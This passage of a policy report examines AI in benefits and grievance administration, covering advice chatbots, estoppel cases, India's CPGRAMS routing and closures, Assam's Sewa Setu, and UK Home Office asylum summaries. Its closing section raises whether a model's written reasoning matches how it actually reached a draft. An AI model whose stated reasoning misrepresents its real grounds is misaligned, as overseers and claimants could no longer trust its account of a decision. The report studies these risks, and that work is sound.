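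Advice from a model can also help claimants recover lost benefits. In spring 2025 Propel, whose app shows SNAP recipients their balance, offered a chatbot to people whose monthly deposit had not arrived. It combined a language model with a detailed written guide, and passed problems it could not solve to staff, who contacted the person directly. About 1,000 people used it. Guarino, who works for Propel, reports in *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* that users got their benefits back sooner than a randomly assigned control group, and that more of them did so within the month. He calls the gains modest and gives no figures.

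Much of the value came from steering people away from unnecessary new applications. A new application starts a 30-day process, but the agency may need only a late form or a missing signature. So "apply anyway" is good advice for Joan, who has no claim yet, but can be poor advice for someone whose payments have just stopped. Propel also tried a fixed series of questions in California, without a model, and this improved the same two outcomes.

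### Why wrong advice seldom binds the state

Estoppel is a legal doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. American courts almost never apply it against the government, so a claimant who loses money by following official advice can rarely use it to make the state stand by that advice.

In June 1974 a woman named Hansen spent about 15 minutes with Don Connelly, a Social Security field representative. He wrongly told her that she did not qualify for a benefit for mothers. The agency's manual instructed staff to recommend a written application to anyone who was unsure, but he did not suggest one. She learned that she qualified in May 1975, applied, and received the maximum 12 months of back payments. If she had applied at the interview, she would have received almost another year of payments, and she sued for the difference.

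The Supreme Court ruled against her in *Schweiker v. Hansen*, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 81-29c* (1981). Congress had required an application before payment, and the courts had to respect its conditions on public money. The manual was an internal handbook with no legal force. The Court feared that if breaching it could bind the government, so could any mistake by one of the hundreds of employees who answered such questions. The Court did not decide whether worse misconduct might change the result.

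The judgment suggests that Connelly may have made his mistake because he did not know about a recent amendment, or because Hansen told him too little. Vals AI found much the same weaknesses in models half a century later.

Hansen had met every condition except the application, but Charles Richmond had earned too much to qualify. He received a federal disability annuity and had asked Navy personnel staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him wrong information, some of it in writing, and he lost six months of benefits after relying on it. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) that the Treasury may pay only what a statute authorises. The Office of Personnel Management explained in a later case that officials could otherwise commit public money against the wishes of Congress through their own unauthorised statements.

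Ho and colleagues found one appeal court that held the federal tax authority to misstatements it had repeated over a decade, but other courts have almost never followed that ruling. The researchers knew of no American estoppel case about a government chatbot. *Hansen* and *Richmond* both concerned federal money, so Joan's position would depend on her state's law.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot said that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its reply linked to a page that ruled out such requests after travel. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the reply, bought full-price tickets and asked for the reduction. The airline refused, and later argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said.

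In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called that argument "remarkable". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

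The decision would not help Joan much. Air Canada's duty of care came from a commercial relationship, which a benefits claimant does not have with the state, and no statute barred the airline from paying. But the reasoning about the link applies to any public website, because an agency cannot fairly expect claimants to discover that its chatbot and its handbook disagree.

Congress has since provided a remedy for people in Hansen's position. A 1989 law, which the Social Security Administration's *Deemed Application Date Based on Misinformation* (1994) put into effect, lets the agency treat an application as if it had been filed earlier if the person shows that wrong information from the agency stopped them from applying. The remedy may not cover chatbots, because an official could read either of two agency texts as excluding software. The agency's *GN 00204.008 Misinformation* (2023), an instruction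 to staff, refers to misinformation "given by an SSA employee". A parallel rule for certain veterans, in the agency's *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation*, requires that the misinformation came from "one of our employees" acting in an official capacity.

### Safeguards for an advice service

Since the courts will seldom repair the damage, an agency has to prevent what it can and offer its own remedy for the rest.

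Fixed code should do every calculation. The model can collect the figures in conversation and send them to a program that applies the rule. For the Florida question, the program would receive $7,000 and $3,000, compute $4,500 and report that the worker meets this test. For Michigan, it would convert a filing date into four named quarters. The model might still send a wrong figure, such as a month's pay entered as a quarter's, so the reply should display the figures with a request that the claimant correct any errors.

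Staff can also keep thresholds and deadlines in a table, each with its full condition and the date it took effect. The software can then block any reply containing a dollar amount or number of days that does not come from the table, the program or the claimant. This check would have stopped South Dakota's $1,700 but not Mississippi's $780, which was a real figure with the wrong condition attached. The software should therefore insert the whole sentence that staff wrote instead of letting the model write one around the number.

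Each statement of a rule should link to the exact passage it came from, preferably with that passage displayed under the answer. This helps caseworkers and careful claimants, and makes errors easier for the agency to find, but it doesn't protect people who don't read the passage. Indiana and Air Canada both linked to the correct rule beneath a wrong answer.

The chatbot should ask about relevant facts before it explains how a rule works. It could ask Joan why she quit and whether she had complained, then explain good cause and offer her the application form with her answers filled in. An official would still judge her reasons.

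The model should also hand over to a person when the claimant asks, when it cannot find a passage that answers the question, or when the matter involves an approaching deadline, stopped payments or an accusation of fraud. The person should receive the conversation so the claimant does not have to start again.

Handing a claimant over to a person works only if someone is available. In a 2021 study cited by Ho and colleagues, researchers made 2,000 calls to government offices, and fewer than 40% of the calls to unemployment agencies reached a live representative. Utah's chat service, open only in business hours, did not respond when Ho and colleagues tried it at various times during those hours. If nobody is free, the agency should book a call for a stated time and, where the law allows, pause any deadline until then. The agency should also record the advice the person gives, because it may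 be wrong, as are about one in ten of the federal tax help line's answers on tax law.

Every claimant should be able to save a transcript with the date and a reference number. Moffatt could prove what the chatbot had said because he had taken a screenshot, but few people will think to do that. The agency's own copy should also include the model version, the passages the search retrieved and the results of any calculation. Some claimants may not want to identify themselves, as with one of Jo and colleagues' participants, who would not have given the chatbot a case number. The service need not require a name, because a reference number on an anonymous transcript still lets its holder prove what the chatbot said.

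Richmond lost even though he had some of his advice in writing, so claimants need more than a transcript. They also need a rule that gives them relief when they are given wrong advice, and it should expressly cover automated advice. Suppose that on 3 March Joan asks the chatbot about quitting her job and is told she cannot claim. She learns otherwise and applies on 9 June, 14 weeks later. At $400 a week, she has lost $5,600. The rule would treat 3 March as her application date and excuse the weekly reports she did not know she had to file. An adjudicator would still decide whether she had good cause for quitting.

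If the model's advice led someone to miss an appeal deadline, the agency would accept the late appeal. If the advice led someone to misreport income, the agency would drop any penalty and waive repayment as far as the law permits. Under *Richmond*, an agency cannot promise to pay what a statute forbids, so much of this would need legislation.

Most people who receive a wrong answer will never learn that it was wrong. When the agency finds a wrong answer, it should search its transcripts for similar ones, write to the recipients who left contact details, and post a correction where the others are likely to see it.

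## Sorting and closing grievances

After an agency registers a grievance, software may send it to the wrong office, or an official may close it while the problem continues. India's national portal, the Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS), is a good place to study both failures because the government publishes detailed monthly figures.

The portal handled about 300,000 grievances in 2014 and about 2.7 million in 2024, according to the Press Information Bureau. *CPGRAMS Crosses 15.2 Lakh Grievances* (2026) reports that citizens filed 1,520,576 between 1 January and 15 July 2026 (a lakh is 100,000). Central ministries took an average of 157 days to close a case in 2014 and now take 13, within the 21-day limit the government set in August 2024.

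### One complaint through the voice chatbot

The portal's voice chatbot, Samadhan Didi, uses the government language service Bhashini to recognise and translate speech. Tech Observer reports that separate models, trained on CPGRAMS data, then classify the complaint. The chatbot also asks follow-up questions, which may come from a large language model.

Sunita Devi, a hypothetical farmer in Uttar Pradesh, stopped receiving her family's farm-support payments when her husband died. The bank says the account is working. The payments can't restart until the *lekhpal*, the official who keeps the village land records, puts the land in her name, and he wants a bribe to do it.

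Sunita speaks Bhojpuri, which is not one of the 22 Indian languages the chatbot supports, so the software may process her speech as Hindi. It could get the name of her village wrong, or miss the short word for "not" and record that the money has arrived.

Even if the transcript is accurate, the translation may mislead. A literal English translation of *lekhpal* is "accountant", which an official in Delhi could take to mean someone at the bank.

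The chatbot must then choose a ministry, department, category and sub-category. Sunita has described a stopped payment, an outdated land record and a demand for a bribe, and one category may not cover all three. A classifier could easily choose banking because the text contains "payment", "account" and "accountant". Her complaint would then be missing from the government's separate count of corruption cases.

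The portal would then route the complaint to a banking official, who could check Sunita's account, truthfully reply that it is active, and close the case. Correct routing can also cause harm, because a complaint about a *lekhpal* might go to the office where he works. The software needs a rule that sends accusations against an official to a different office.

Small losses add up over these four steps. If each step preserved the essential facts 95% of the time, and errors at one step were independent of errors at the others, about 81% of complaints would arrive intact:

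0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

A good follow-up question, such as "Who asked you for money?", could recover some of what was lost. The real error rates may be higher or lower than in this example. The May report on the states (CPGRAMS, 2026) describes the chatbot's features but not their error rates.

People who choose a category from the portal's menus also make mistakes, so the chatbot could still be an improvement. In June 2026, 1,917 of the 7,461 new complaints to the railways ministry, or 26%, were in the category "Others". The government's performance index gives ministries a better score if they have fewer complaints in that category. But a model that never chose "Others" would improve the score even if many of its choices were wrong, so the agency also has to check whether the model chose the right categories.

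### What the official figures leave out

The government reports that 76% of citizens were satisfied in the first half of 2026. The figure comes from the portal's call centre, which records whether each closed case is resolved, and the 76% counts only those marked as resolved. The underlying numbers are in the May report on the states and the June report on central ministries (CPGRAMS, 2026).

| | Central ministries, January–June 2026 | States and territories, January–May 2026 |
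|---|---|---|
| Feedback collected | 266,560 | 141,327 |
| Marked resolved | 152,233 (57%) | 62,040 (44%) |
| Satisfied | 116,280 | 39,358 |
| Satisfied, as a share of resolved cases | 76% | 63% |
| Satisfied, as a share of all feedback | 44% | 28% |

The choice of denominator also makes a large difference for individual ministries. In June, 80% of people whose labour ministry cases were marked resolved said they were satisfied, but those satisfied people made up only 45% of everyone who gave feedback on the ministry. The ministry scored 51% on the performance index, which also includes everyone who gave feedback but counts partial and delayed resolutions as successes.

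Dissatisfaction does not prove that an official closed a case wrongly. Some people ask for things the law does not allow, and even a clear and correct refusal will disappoint them. But in six months the centre marked 114,327 cases with central ministries as "Not Resolved". The centre calls people after their cases are closed, so the label probably records what they said on the call.

*Govt Develops AI-HI Hybrid Model to Boost Citizen Grievance Redressal* (2026) reports that Jitendra Singh, the minister responsible for the portal, acknowledged that people often remained dissatisfied after officials had formally disposed of their complaints. He proposed combining AI with "Human Intelligence" to address this.

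Central ministries received 32,269 appeals in June, about one for every six grievances they closed. They took 21 days on average to close an appeal, but 36 ministries and departments averaged more than the 30 days allowed.

The states' backlog of grievances rose by 36% to 233,714 between January and July 2026, according to the July report on the states from CPGRAMS (2026). The states received 601,120 grievances in that period and closed 539,039. In Himachal Pradesh, 97% of open cases were more than 21 days old. Delhi's chief secretary expressed concern about the city's backlog in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi government directs officials to ensure timely disposal of public grievances* (2026). Central ministries came closer to keeping up in July, when they received 220,909 grievances and closed 216,827, according to CPGRAMS (2026).

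The chatbot may have added to the backlog by making it easier to complain. New registrations on the portal rose from 65,174 in May to 107,186 in July. But complaints to the states had been rising for most of the year, from 71,714 in January to 88,057 in April, so the chatbot can account for at most part of the increase.

Average closing times can hide a backlog because they include only closed cases. By the end of May, Nagaland had closed seven of its 1,383 grievances in 2026, and its average closing time was two days. By the end of July it had closed 13, and the average was 439 days. An agency should publish the age of its open cases beside the average for its closed ones.

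### How a deadline rewards empty replies

Suppose Sunita's complaint does reach the right district office, and an official opens it on day 18. Getting the land record corrected would help her, but it could take another six weeks and miss the deadline. He could instead meet the deadline by replying that he has forwarded the matter for necessary action and closing the case that afternoon.

In *Beyond Digital-Box Ticking*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, Pal argues that the 21-day limit has encouraged this behaviour. Pal writes that officials send standard replies such as "noted for future action" and mark the complaint as resolved. Pal does not measure how common these replies are, but they would help explain why so many people say their closed cases are unresolved.

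The performance index gives ministries a reason to answer quickly. Closing cases within 21 days with a report of the action taken counts for 20.25% of the score, satisfaction for 15%, and having few appeals for another 15%. Raising the share of prompt closures by ten percentage points therefore adds about 2 points out of 100 to a ministry's score, while raising satisfaction by the same amount adds 1.5.

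The index penalises empty replies if they lead to appeals or poor feedback. But if Sunita gives up without appealing, the ministry's score benefits just as if she had been satisfied.

Language models could make empty replies harder to spot. A standard reply is usually easy to recognise, but a model can write one that addresses Sunita by name, repeats her dates, explains the payment scheme and apologises for the delay without stating that anyone has done anything. The reports on CPGRAMS do not describe officials using models in this way, so this is a risk rather than a known practice. A simple precaution is to require each reply to state what an official did, when they did it and what will happen next, or to give the reason for refusing.

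### Using AI to find empty closures

The government plans to include an AI tool that assesses the quality of replies in the next version of the portal, NextGen CPGRAMS. According to the Press Information Bureau, the tool will identify cases that officials transferred or closed "without effective resolution".

A language model could do some of the checking of closed cases well, by comparing each complaint with the reply and flagging replies that ignored the main point, reused a standard text or only announced a transfer. It could read every closed case, whereas the call centre collected only 42,226 responses about central ministries in June, a month in which those ministries closed 199,968 cases.

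But the reply contains only the official's account of what happened. If the official writes that the department paid Sunita ₹2,000 on 4 August, a model cannot determine from the text whether the money arrived. It would need the payment record or, for a broken streetlight, a photograph or the complainant's confirmation. Officials who know that a model grades their replies may also learn which wording passes, or have another model write it.

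The government could use the feedback calls to test the tool by running it on cases where the call centre has already spoken to the complainant. The tool would not see what the complainant said, and the government would compare its flags with those answers. Suppose that 440 of 1,000 such cases are unresolved, close to the actual rate in June, and the tool flags 300 cases as unresolved, 260 of them correctly. That makes 87% of its flags correct, but it misses the other 180 unresolved cases, or 41% of the 440. If the government counted every unflagged case as resolved, it would report a 70% resolution rate when the true rate was 56%.

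Someone independent would have to do this checking, because the department that runs the portal also publishes its results and would probably run the new tool. In March 2025 a member of parliament asked about "procedural closures" and which third-party audits examined the quality of resolutions. The answer, in the Ministry of Personnel, Public Grievances and Pensions' *Efficacy of Grievance Redressal by CPGRAMS* (2025), gave the number of cases closed and of feedback surveys, and the results of the performance index, which an institute in Hyderabad had prepared, but mentioned no audit of closed cases. India's national auditor could audit them if it had access to the original complaints, the replies and the tool's results.

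### Closing complaints without an official in Assam

The state of Assam already closes some complaints automatically. Its online services portal, Sewa Setu, handles more than 10,000 applications a day and received 1,722 grievances in April 2026. Deka and Bezbaruah (2026), who work for the government's technology agency, describe a system that sorts grievances into three groups.

| Type of complaint | What the software does next |
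|---|---|
| Payment | Checks the transaction with the payment company; if it succeeded, closes the case and texts the citizen; otherwise sends it to an engineer |
| Delay | Collects a day's complaints and emails them to the department the next morning |
| Technical fault | Assigns the case to an engineer and closes it when the engineer marks the work as finished |

The system uses a language model only to sort complaints. Ordinary workflow software does the rest by fixed rules. The model is a version of RoBERTa, which was released in 2019, that the developers trained further on Sewa Setu's own complaints. It is far smaller than the models behind today's chatbots, and it chooses a label but writes no text. The developers call the system "agentic", but their description includes no generative model that plans actions or writes replies.

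This division of work is sensible because an auditor can trace a closure to a label and a transaction record, and the payment check relies on evidence from outside the complaint. The main gain is speed. The developers report that the system sorts more than 94% of complaints correctly, compared with 95% to 100% for staff. At 94%, it would have put about 100 of April's complaints in the wrong group.

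The worst errors would be in cases that close automatically. Suppose a man writes, "I paid for my daughter's certificate and it never came." If the model labels this a payment problem, the software confirms that his payment succeeded and closes the case. Every step after the label works as designed, but he still has no certificate. Sewa Setu could prevent this by checking whether the department has delivered the service before closing the case, and by letting him reopen it by replying to the text message.

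### When citizens use chatbots to complain

Citizens are using language models too, and British public bodies report that they are struggling to answer the resulting complaints. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of Guardian reporting, gives several examples. An organisation of local government lawyers said most complaints had become ten times longer, and the longest it knew of ran to about 200 pages. A senior caseworker for a member of parliament estimated about half of the office's emails involved AI. Some letters cite foreign court cases that do not apply in Britain.

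Length alone could cause much of the extra work. At 250 words a minute, an official needs just over a minute to read a 300-word letter and 12 minutes to read one of 3,000 words. For 40 letters, the difference is more than seven hours of reading, not counting the time to check facts and write replies.

Researchers found 84 cases in 11 countries in which public bodies or credible observers blamed AI for a surge in requests or claims, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. In November 2026, Thomas's *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* described a growing "wave" of AI-assisted messages to Newport City Council in Wales.

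It is less clear how much of the increase AI has caused. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen British bodies that investigate complaints and found a broad upward trend. None of those bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's part in the trend. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above its previous peak. Worse services could also lead to more complaints, and staff cannot reliably tell who used a chatbot.

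The same trend can also mean that more people are getting a hearing. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) argues that public bodies have long relied on effort to limit access, because people give up when a process seems slow or in need of expertise. This keeps out people with good complaints as well as bad ones, and people who find writing difficult probably suffer most. If a chatbot helps someone like Sunita write a letter the council can act on, the extra letter is a benefit.

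Both readings are probably right. If a public body was coping only because people gave up, it had a hidden backlog, and chatbots may now be exposing it. But more complaints do not bring more staff, and someone with an urgent two-line message may wait behind a 200-page file. Local Government Lawyer notes that public bodies have legal duties to consider and answer what they receive, so they cannot ignore letters just because they look machine-written.

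Some bodies have responded to the overload with word limits or fixed forms. A strict limit could exclude the most complicated cases, and mySociety warns that hasty responses may bring back the old barriers in new forms. Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft initial replies. One AI tool might then expand a citizen's short account into ten pages and another reduce it to a paragraph, and each step could introduce errors. The council would also need to ensure that its drafts were not the fluent, empty replies described above.

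A better approach is to use a form that makes long letters unnecessary. It could ask what happened, what the person wants done and whether anything is urgent, and accept supporting documents separately. If a model prepares a summary, the complainant should approve it before an official relies on it. If a complaint cites an invented precedent, staff should ignore the precedent and still investigate the problem, such as a missed bin collection or an unpaid care bill. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, offers public bodies website text that asks people who draft information requests with AI to check that the final wording reflects what they need.

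When many people complain about the same fault, one investigation and a published answer can replace hundreds of separate replies. This depends on accurate sorting. If the software files half the complaints about farm payments under banking, officials may not notice that the complaints share a cause.

### Checks a grievance system needs

Before filing a complaint, a chatbot should translate the English version that the official will receive back into the person's own language, read it to them, and ask whether it is right. If the chatbot repeated only Sunita's original words, she could not detect a mistake in the translation. Translating back might still hide an error by turning "accountant" into *lekhpal* again, so the official should also receive the recording and the original transcript. The agency can give the translation software a list of official titles with fixed translations. Anyone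 whose language the chatbot does not support should be able to speak to a person.

The agency should also measure its misrouting rate, the share of complaints that go to the wrong office. Counting only transfers would miss complaints that the wrong office closed instead of passing on. Staff should decide where each complaint in a sample belongs without seeing the model's choice, and the agency should compare their answers with the model's. If offices transferred 40 misrouted complaints in a sample of 1,000 and wrongly closed another 30, the transfer rate would be 4% but the misrouting rate would be 7%. The agency should calculate the misrouting rate separately for each language and for speech and text, since a good average could hide a poor result for Bhojpuri speakers.

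A dissatisfied person should be able to reopen a case with a single reply. According to The Hitavada's *Sai inaugurates CM Helpline, 1076* (2026), a telephone helpline launched in Chhattisgarh in June 2026 automatically sends such cases to a higher authority for re-examination. CPGRAMS could do the same whenever someone tells its call centre that a closed case is unresolved. The reopened case should keep its original filing date, so that an early closure does not restart the clock. If the complaint is about a stopped payment, the agency must also treat it as a claim and tell the person about any right of appeal.

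Finally, people outside the office that closed the cases should audit a random sample of them, including cases that no software flagged and no citizen reopened. The auditors should contact each complainant and, where possible, check payment records or visit the site. For each case they can record whether the office fixed the problem, refused with valid reasons, passed the complaint on or did nothing. If the government excluded cases of the last two kinds from an office's count of prompt closures, an official who forwarded Sunita's complaint on day 18 would gain nothing by marking it as resolved.

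## Checking summaries, draft decisions and reasons

An official deciding a claim may have to read an interview transcript of 50 pages or more, and some agencies now supply a language model's summary of it. The official may then start from a model's draft of the ruling, as referees would with the tool Nevada has commissioned. If a summary invents a date, anyone who looks for that date in the file will easily catch the error. An omission is harder to detect, and it can determine the outcome of a claim even when every sentence of the summary is true.

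### How an accurate summary can mislead

Elias is an invented asylum seeker, a printer who fled his country after police arrested him in 2023. The table shows five of his interview answers beside a model's summary of the transcript. The summary's sentences are numbered in the order they appear in the summary.

| Elias's answer | Matching sentence in the summary |
|---|---|
| Police arrested me in March because I had printed leaflets for the opposition. They held me for two nights and beat me. | 3. He claims that police detained him for two nights over political leaflets and mistreated him. |
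| My uncle paid and they let me go. An officer told me that next time I would not come out. | 4. Police released him after a relative paid. |
| I left in October. Until then I slept in my cousin's shop, because the police had come to my house twice. | 1. The claimant remained in his country for seven months after his release. |
| At my first interview I said the arrest was in April. I had a fever that day, and the interpreter spoke another dialect. | 2. He has given two different dates for his arrest. |
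| In January my brother sent me a photograph. The police had come back with a paper that had my name on it. | None |

Asylum depends largely on what would happen to a person who went back. The summary omits the best evidence on that point, which is the officer's threat, the visits to the house and the paper with Elias's name. An official who reads only the summary sees a man who stayed for seven months without trouble and then changed his story.

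The order and tone of the summary make this worse. It opens with the two points that count against Elias, so the official reads about the arrest with doubts already in mind. The summary's "mistreated" is milder than his "beat me". The word "claims" casts doubt on the arrest but not on the seven-month stay, although both facts come from Elias.

By one count, the transcript contains eleven facts that bear on the claim, and the summary includes six of them. A checker who traced every sentence of the summary back to the transcript would find no mistakes, because the transcript supports all six. A reader who didn't know that Elias spent seven months in hiding wouldn't notice a gap either, because those months would seem uneventful. To find the five missing facts, the checker has to start from the transcript and look for each relevant fact in the summary.

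A human colleague could write an equally bad summary, but would have read the transcript and might remember the cousin's shop if asked. If a model writes the summary and the official relies on it, perhaps nobody at the agency knows what Elias said.

### The Home Office's pilots

The best publicly documented systems of this kind are two tools that the UK Home Office uses in asylum cases. Asylum seekers are not citizens of the country that decides their claims, but the task is the same as in a benefits office, which is to condense evidence for an official who must decide what someone is legally entitled to.

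The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of two tools between May and December 2024. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts, and Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in the countries people have fled. The pilots compared decision-makers who used a tool with a group who did not.

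| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Decision-makers in the comparison group | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Would continue using it | 65% | 54% |
| Doubts about accuracy | 23% not fully confident | 5% not confident |

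Technical specialists read every summary before any decision-maker could use it. They judged 9% inaccurate or incomplete and removed those from the pilot. The department then reviewed a sample of decisions and found that quality was about the same with and without the tool, but the evaluation does not give the sample size. The summaries used in the pilot had already passed the specialists' check, so the result does not apply to unchecked summaries.

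Only 42% of survey respondents felt the summaries gave them the right amount of information. The summaries also had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some staff said they saved little time as a result.

The department interviewed 11 users about over-reliance, and none felt that a summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, because people cannot report the effect of a fact they never saw. An official who did not know that Elias had been in hiding would sincerely say that the summary had made no difference.

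The 32% time saving also needs an explanation. It means the comparison group must have spent about 72 minutes reviewing each transcript. In *Asylum*, the Home Office minister Norris (2026) told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence specific to a claimant before deciding. If they do, the saving cannot come from skipping the transcript. Staff might have picked up cases more quickly after a break, as users described the summary as a refresher. Some might also have read less of the transcript, or read it less carefully. The pilot relied on self-reported times, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

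### What changed after the roll-out

The department gave all asylum decision-makers the policy search tool from July 2025 and the summaries from April 2026. Open Rights Group, a British non-profit that campaigns on digital rights, investigated both tools for six months, using freedom of information requests and questions that two members of parliament put to the department between March and August 2026. It published its findings in October 2026 in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which identifies the model behind both tools as OpenAI's GPT-4o, an old model by current standards.

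The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed an initial assessment. They examined 56 at a second stage, and 30 failed. Open Rights Group calculates that those 30 are 15% of the whole sample, and points out that both the 22% and the 15% are well above the pilot's 9%.

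It is unclear how the two stages relate. If the specialists rechecked doubtful summaries, 15% may be the share of confirmed failures. If they applied a further test to summaries that had passed, the total could exceed 22%. The sample is also small. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, sampling error alone would put the first-stage rate between 17% and 28%, and the 15% figure between 10% and 20%. The true rate is therefore probably higher than in the pilot, unless the pilot's reviewers applied a more lenient standard.

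The standard matters more than the exact rate, but Open Rights Group notes that the procedure for failing a summary is unclear. If the specialists only traced each sentence to the transcript, Elias's summary would pass.

Faulty summaries also now reach decision-makers, whereas specialists removed them first during the pilot. Since the roll-out, specialists have checked about 0.3% of summaries, and staff receive the rest unchecked. Open Rights Group estimates that the department processed 70,000 cases in those four months. If 15% of them had faulty summaries, that would be roughly 10,000 cases. Staff can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox. The Slow AI's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* notes that the inbox received seven reports in four months, and argues that this count doesn't measure the quality of the summaries because people seldom use voluntary channels.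 Staff also have to notice an error before they can report it.

In April, Norris wrote that specialists were still testing the policy search tool, but in August another minister, Anna Turley, confirmed that the testing had stopped. The tool works from country notes that already condense other reports, so a qualification that the note's writer shortened may disappear when the model shortens the note. On the interview summaries, Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that a model trained mostly on English-language, Western text may misread interviews with people whose first language is not English. That is plausible. The pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it was too small to test the claim.

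The Home Office responds that trained caseworkers decide every claim. It told WIRED that the tools help with "navigating interview records and policy information" and promised to publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The failure rates count faulty summaries, not wrongful refusals, and an official who reads the transcript properly may catch the fault. But this defence depends on officials reading the transcript as carefully as they did before the tool was introduced, which the department has not shown.

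Outsiders cannot easily check the summaries. In April, a member of parliament asked about error rates. Norris replied a week before the summaries went live, repeating the pilot's figures. In June, the Information Commissioner ruled that the department could withhold further details of its pilot testing (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group (2026) discusses the risk that inaccurate information enters the decision-making process and raises the question of a claimant's right to correct a summary. In October, the borders inspector, who had earlier found that one tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied", was considering whether to investigate.

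Open Rights Group also disputes the promised efficiency. It calculates that the average number of initial decisions a month has fallen by about 42% since April 2026, compared with the same period in 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision has risen by 29%. These figures do not show that the tools slowed anyone down, because the number of people waiting for an initial decision had halved in the year to June, leaving the department fewer cases to decide, and many other things may have changed.

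WIRED calls the underlying model GPT-4 and reports that OpenAI will retire it in January 2027. If the Home Office has to switch models, the existing error rates will no longer apply to the tool its staff use. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the department would have to measure the error rates again.

### Decisions that cite missing documents

In July 2026, a British judge considered the Home Office's refusal of asylum to a Moroccan woman who said she had fled a forced marriage. The department had relied on an official note that said she and her child could safely return. The judge found that the note had probably never existed, as Betty de G. reports in *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (2026). WIRED reports that the judge suspected a model had invented the note, but does not say whether either asylum tool was involved.

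A Canadian judge found a similar fault in a decision to take away the refugee status of a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. The adjudicator had relied on a "phantom" citation, and the judge ruled that this undermined the decision, according to Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*.

People miscopied and misremembered citations before language models existed, so a missing source does not prove that a model wrote the passage. Either way, somebody has to open each cited document before the decision goes out. This takes a few minutes and would have exposed both errors.

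### Can generated text supply the reasons for a decision?

A draft may cite real documents and correct facts and still misstate why the agency reached its result. The legal scholars Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) argue in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* that this problem rules out generated reasons altogether.

They imagine a program that scores disability claims by the words in them. A claimant might need 100 points to qualify. She would lose 50 points if her medical notes said she could walk, but only 25 if they added that she uses a walker and can go no further than 300 feet. A person could follow that rule, but a program that learns from past claims would find exceptions to it, then exceptions to the exceptions, until nobody could explain a particular score. The agency still owes the claimant reasons, so it asks a chatbot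 trained on past rulings to write some. The chatbot produces a good imitation of a ruling, perhaps comparing her case with earlier ones, but those comparisons played no part in her score.

Pasquale and Malgieri object that language models fabricate facts and can be biased. They add that a program that predicts the next word does not understand the case. Their main objection, which would remain even if those faults disappeared, is that the chatbot builds its explanation to fit a result that already exists, so the explanation has no connection with the real grounds of the decision. They also value the act of writing because a judge who has to explain a hasty decision may go back to the statute, see a problem and change her mind. A tool that instantly writes a good argument for her first view takes away that opportunity.

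They would let a scoring program speed up the most urgent and obvious approvals without written reasons, but they would never let automation refuse a claim that is even minimally plausible.

The objection that language models only predict the next word has weakened since 2024. Newer models can write long arguments about facts and rules that a reader can check step by step, and the quality of an argument does not depend on how it was produced. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh had earlier proposed judging such programs by their output, arguing that courts could use them if experts could not tell their written opinions from those of human judges. Pasquale and Malgieri reply that judges would have to keep repeating the test because the law changes.

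People also often write their reasons after they have decided, which is one reply to the objection that a model's stated reasons may not be the real grounds of its decision. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a well-known experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why, nobody mentioned its position. An adjudicator who distrusts a claimant's manner may likewise write a ruling that cites dates, and believe that the dates decided it.

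This reply is fair, but how much it helps depends on what the reasons are for. An appeal tribunal mostly needs a justification it can test. It checks whether the file supports the stated facts and whether the law leads from those facts to this result, so it matters little whether the reasons were written before or after the decision. But a claimant who suspects prejudice, or an auditor looking for a hidden pattern, needs to know what produced the decision. Human reasons are unreliable for this purpose, but that doesn't justify adding another unreliable source.

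It also matters who chose the outcome. If an adjudicator reads Joan Pruitt's file, decides that a dangerous loading bay was good cause for quitting, notes why, and has a model turn the notes into a ruling, the ruling gives the adjudicator's own reasons. If the model chooses both the outcome and the reasons, and the adjudicator only finds them persuasive, Pasquale and Malgieri's objection applies in full.

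### Whether a model's stated reasoning matches its behaviour

Many models write out intermediate reasoning. Research from 2025 suggests that agencies should be cautious about treating it as a record of how a model reached its draft.

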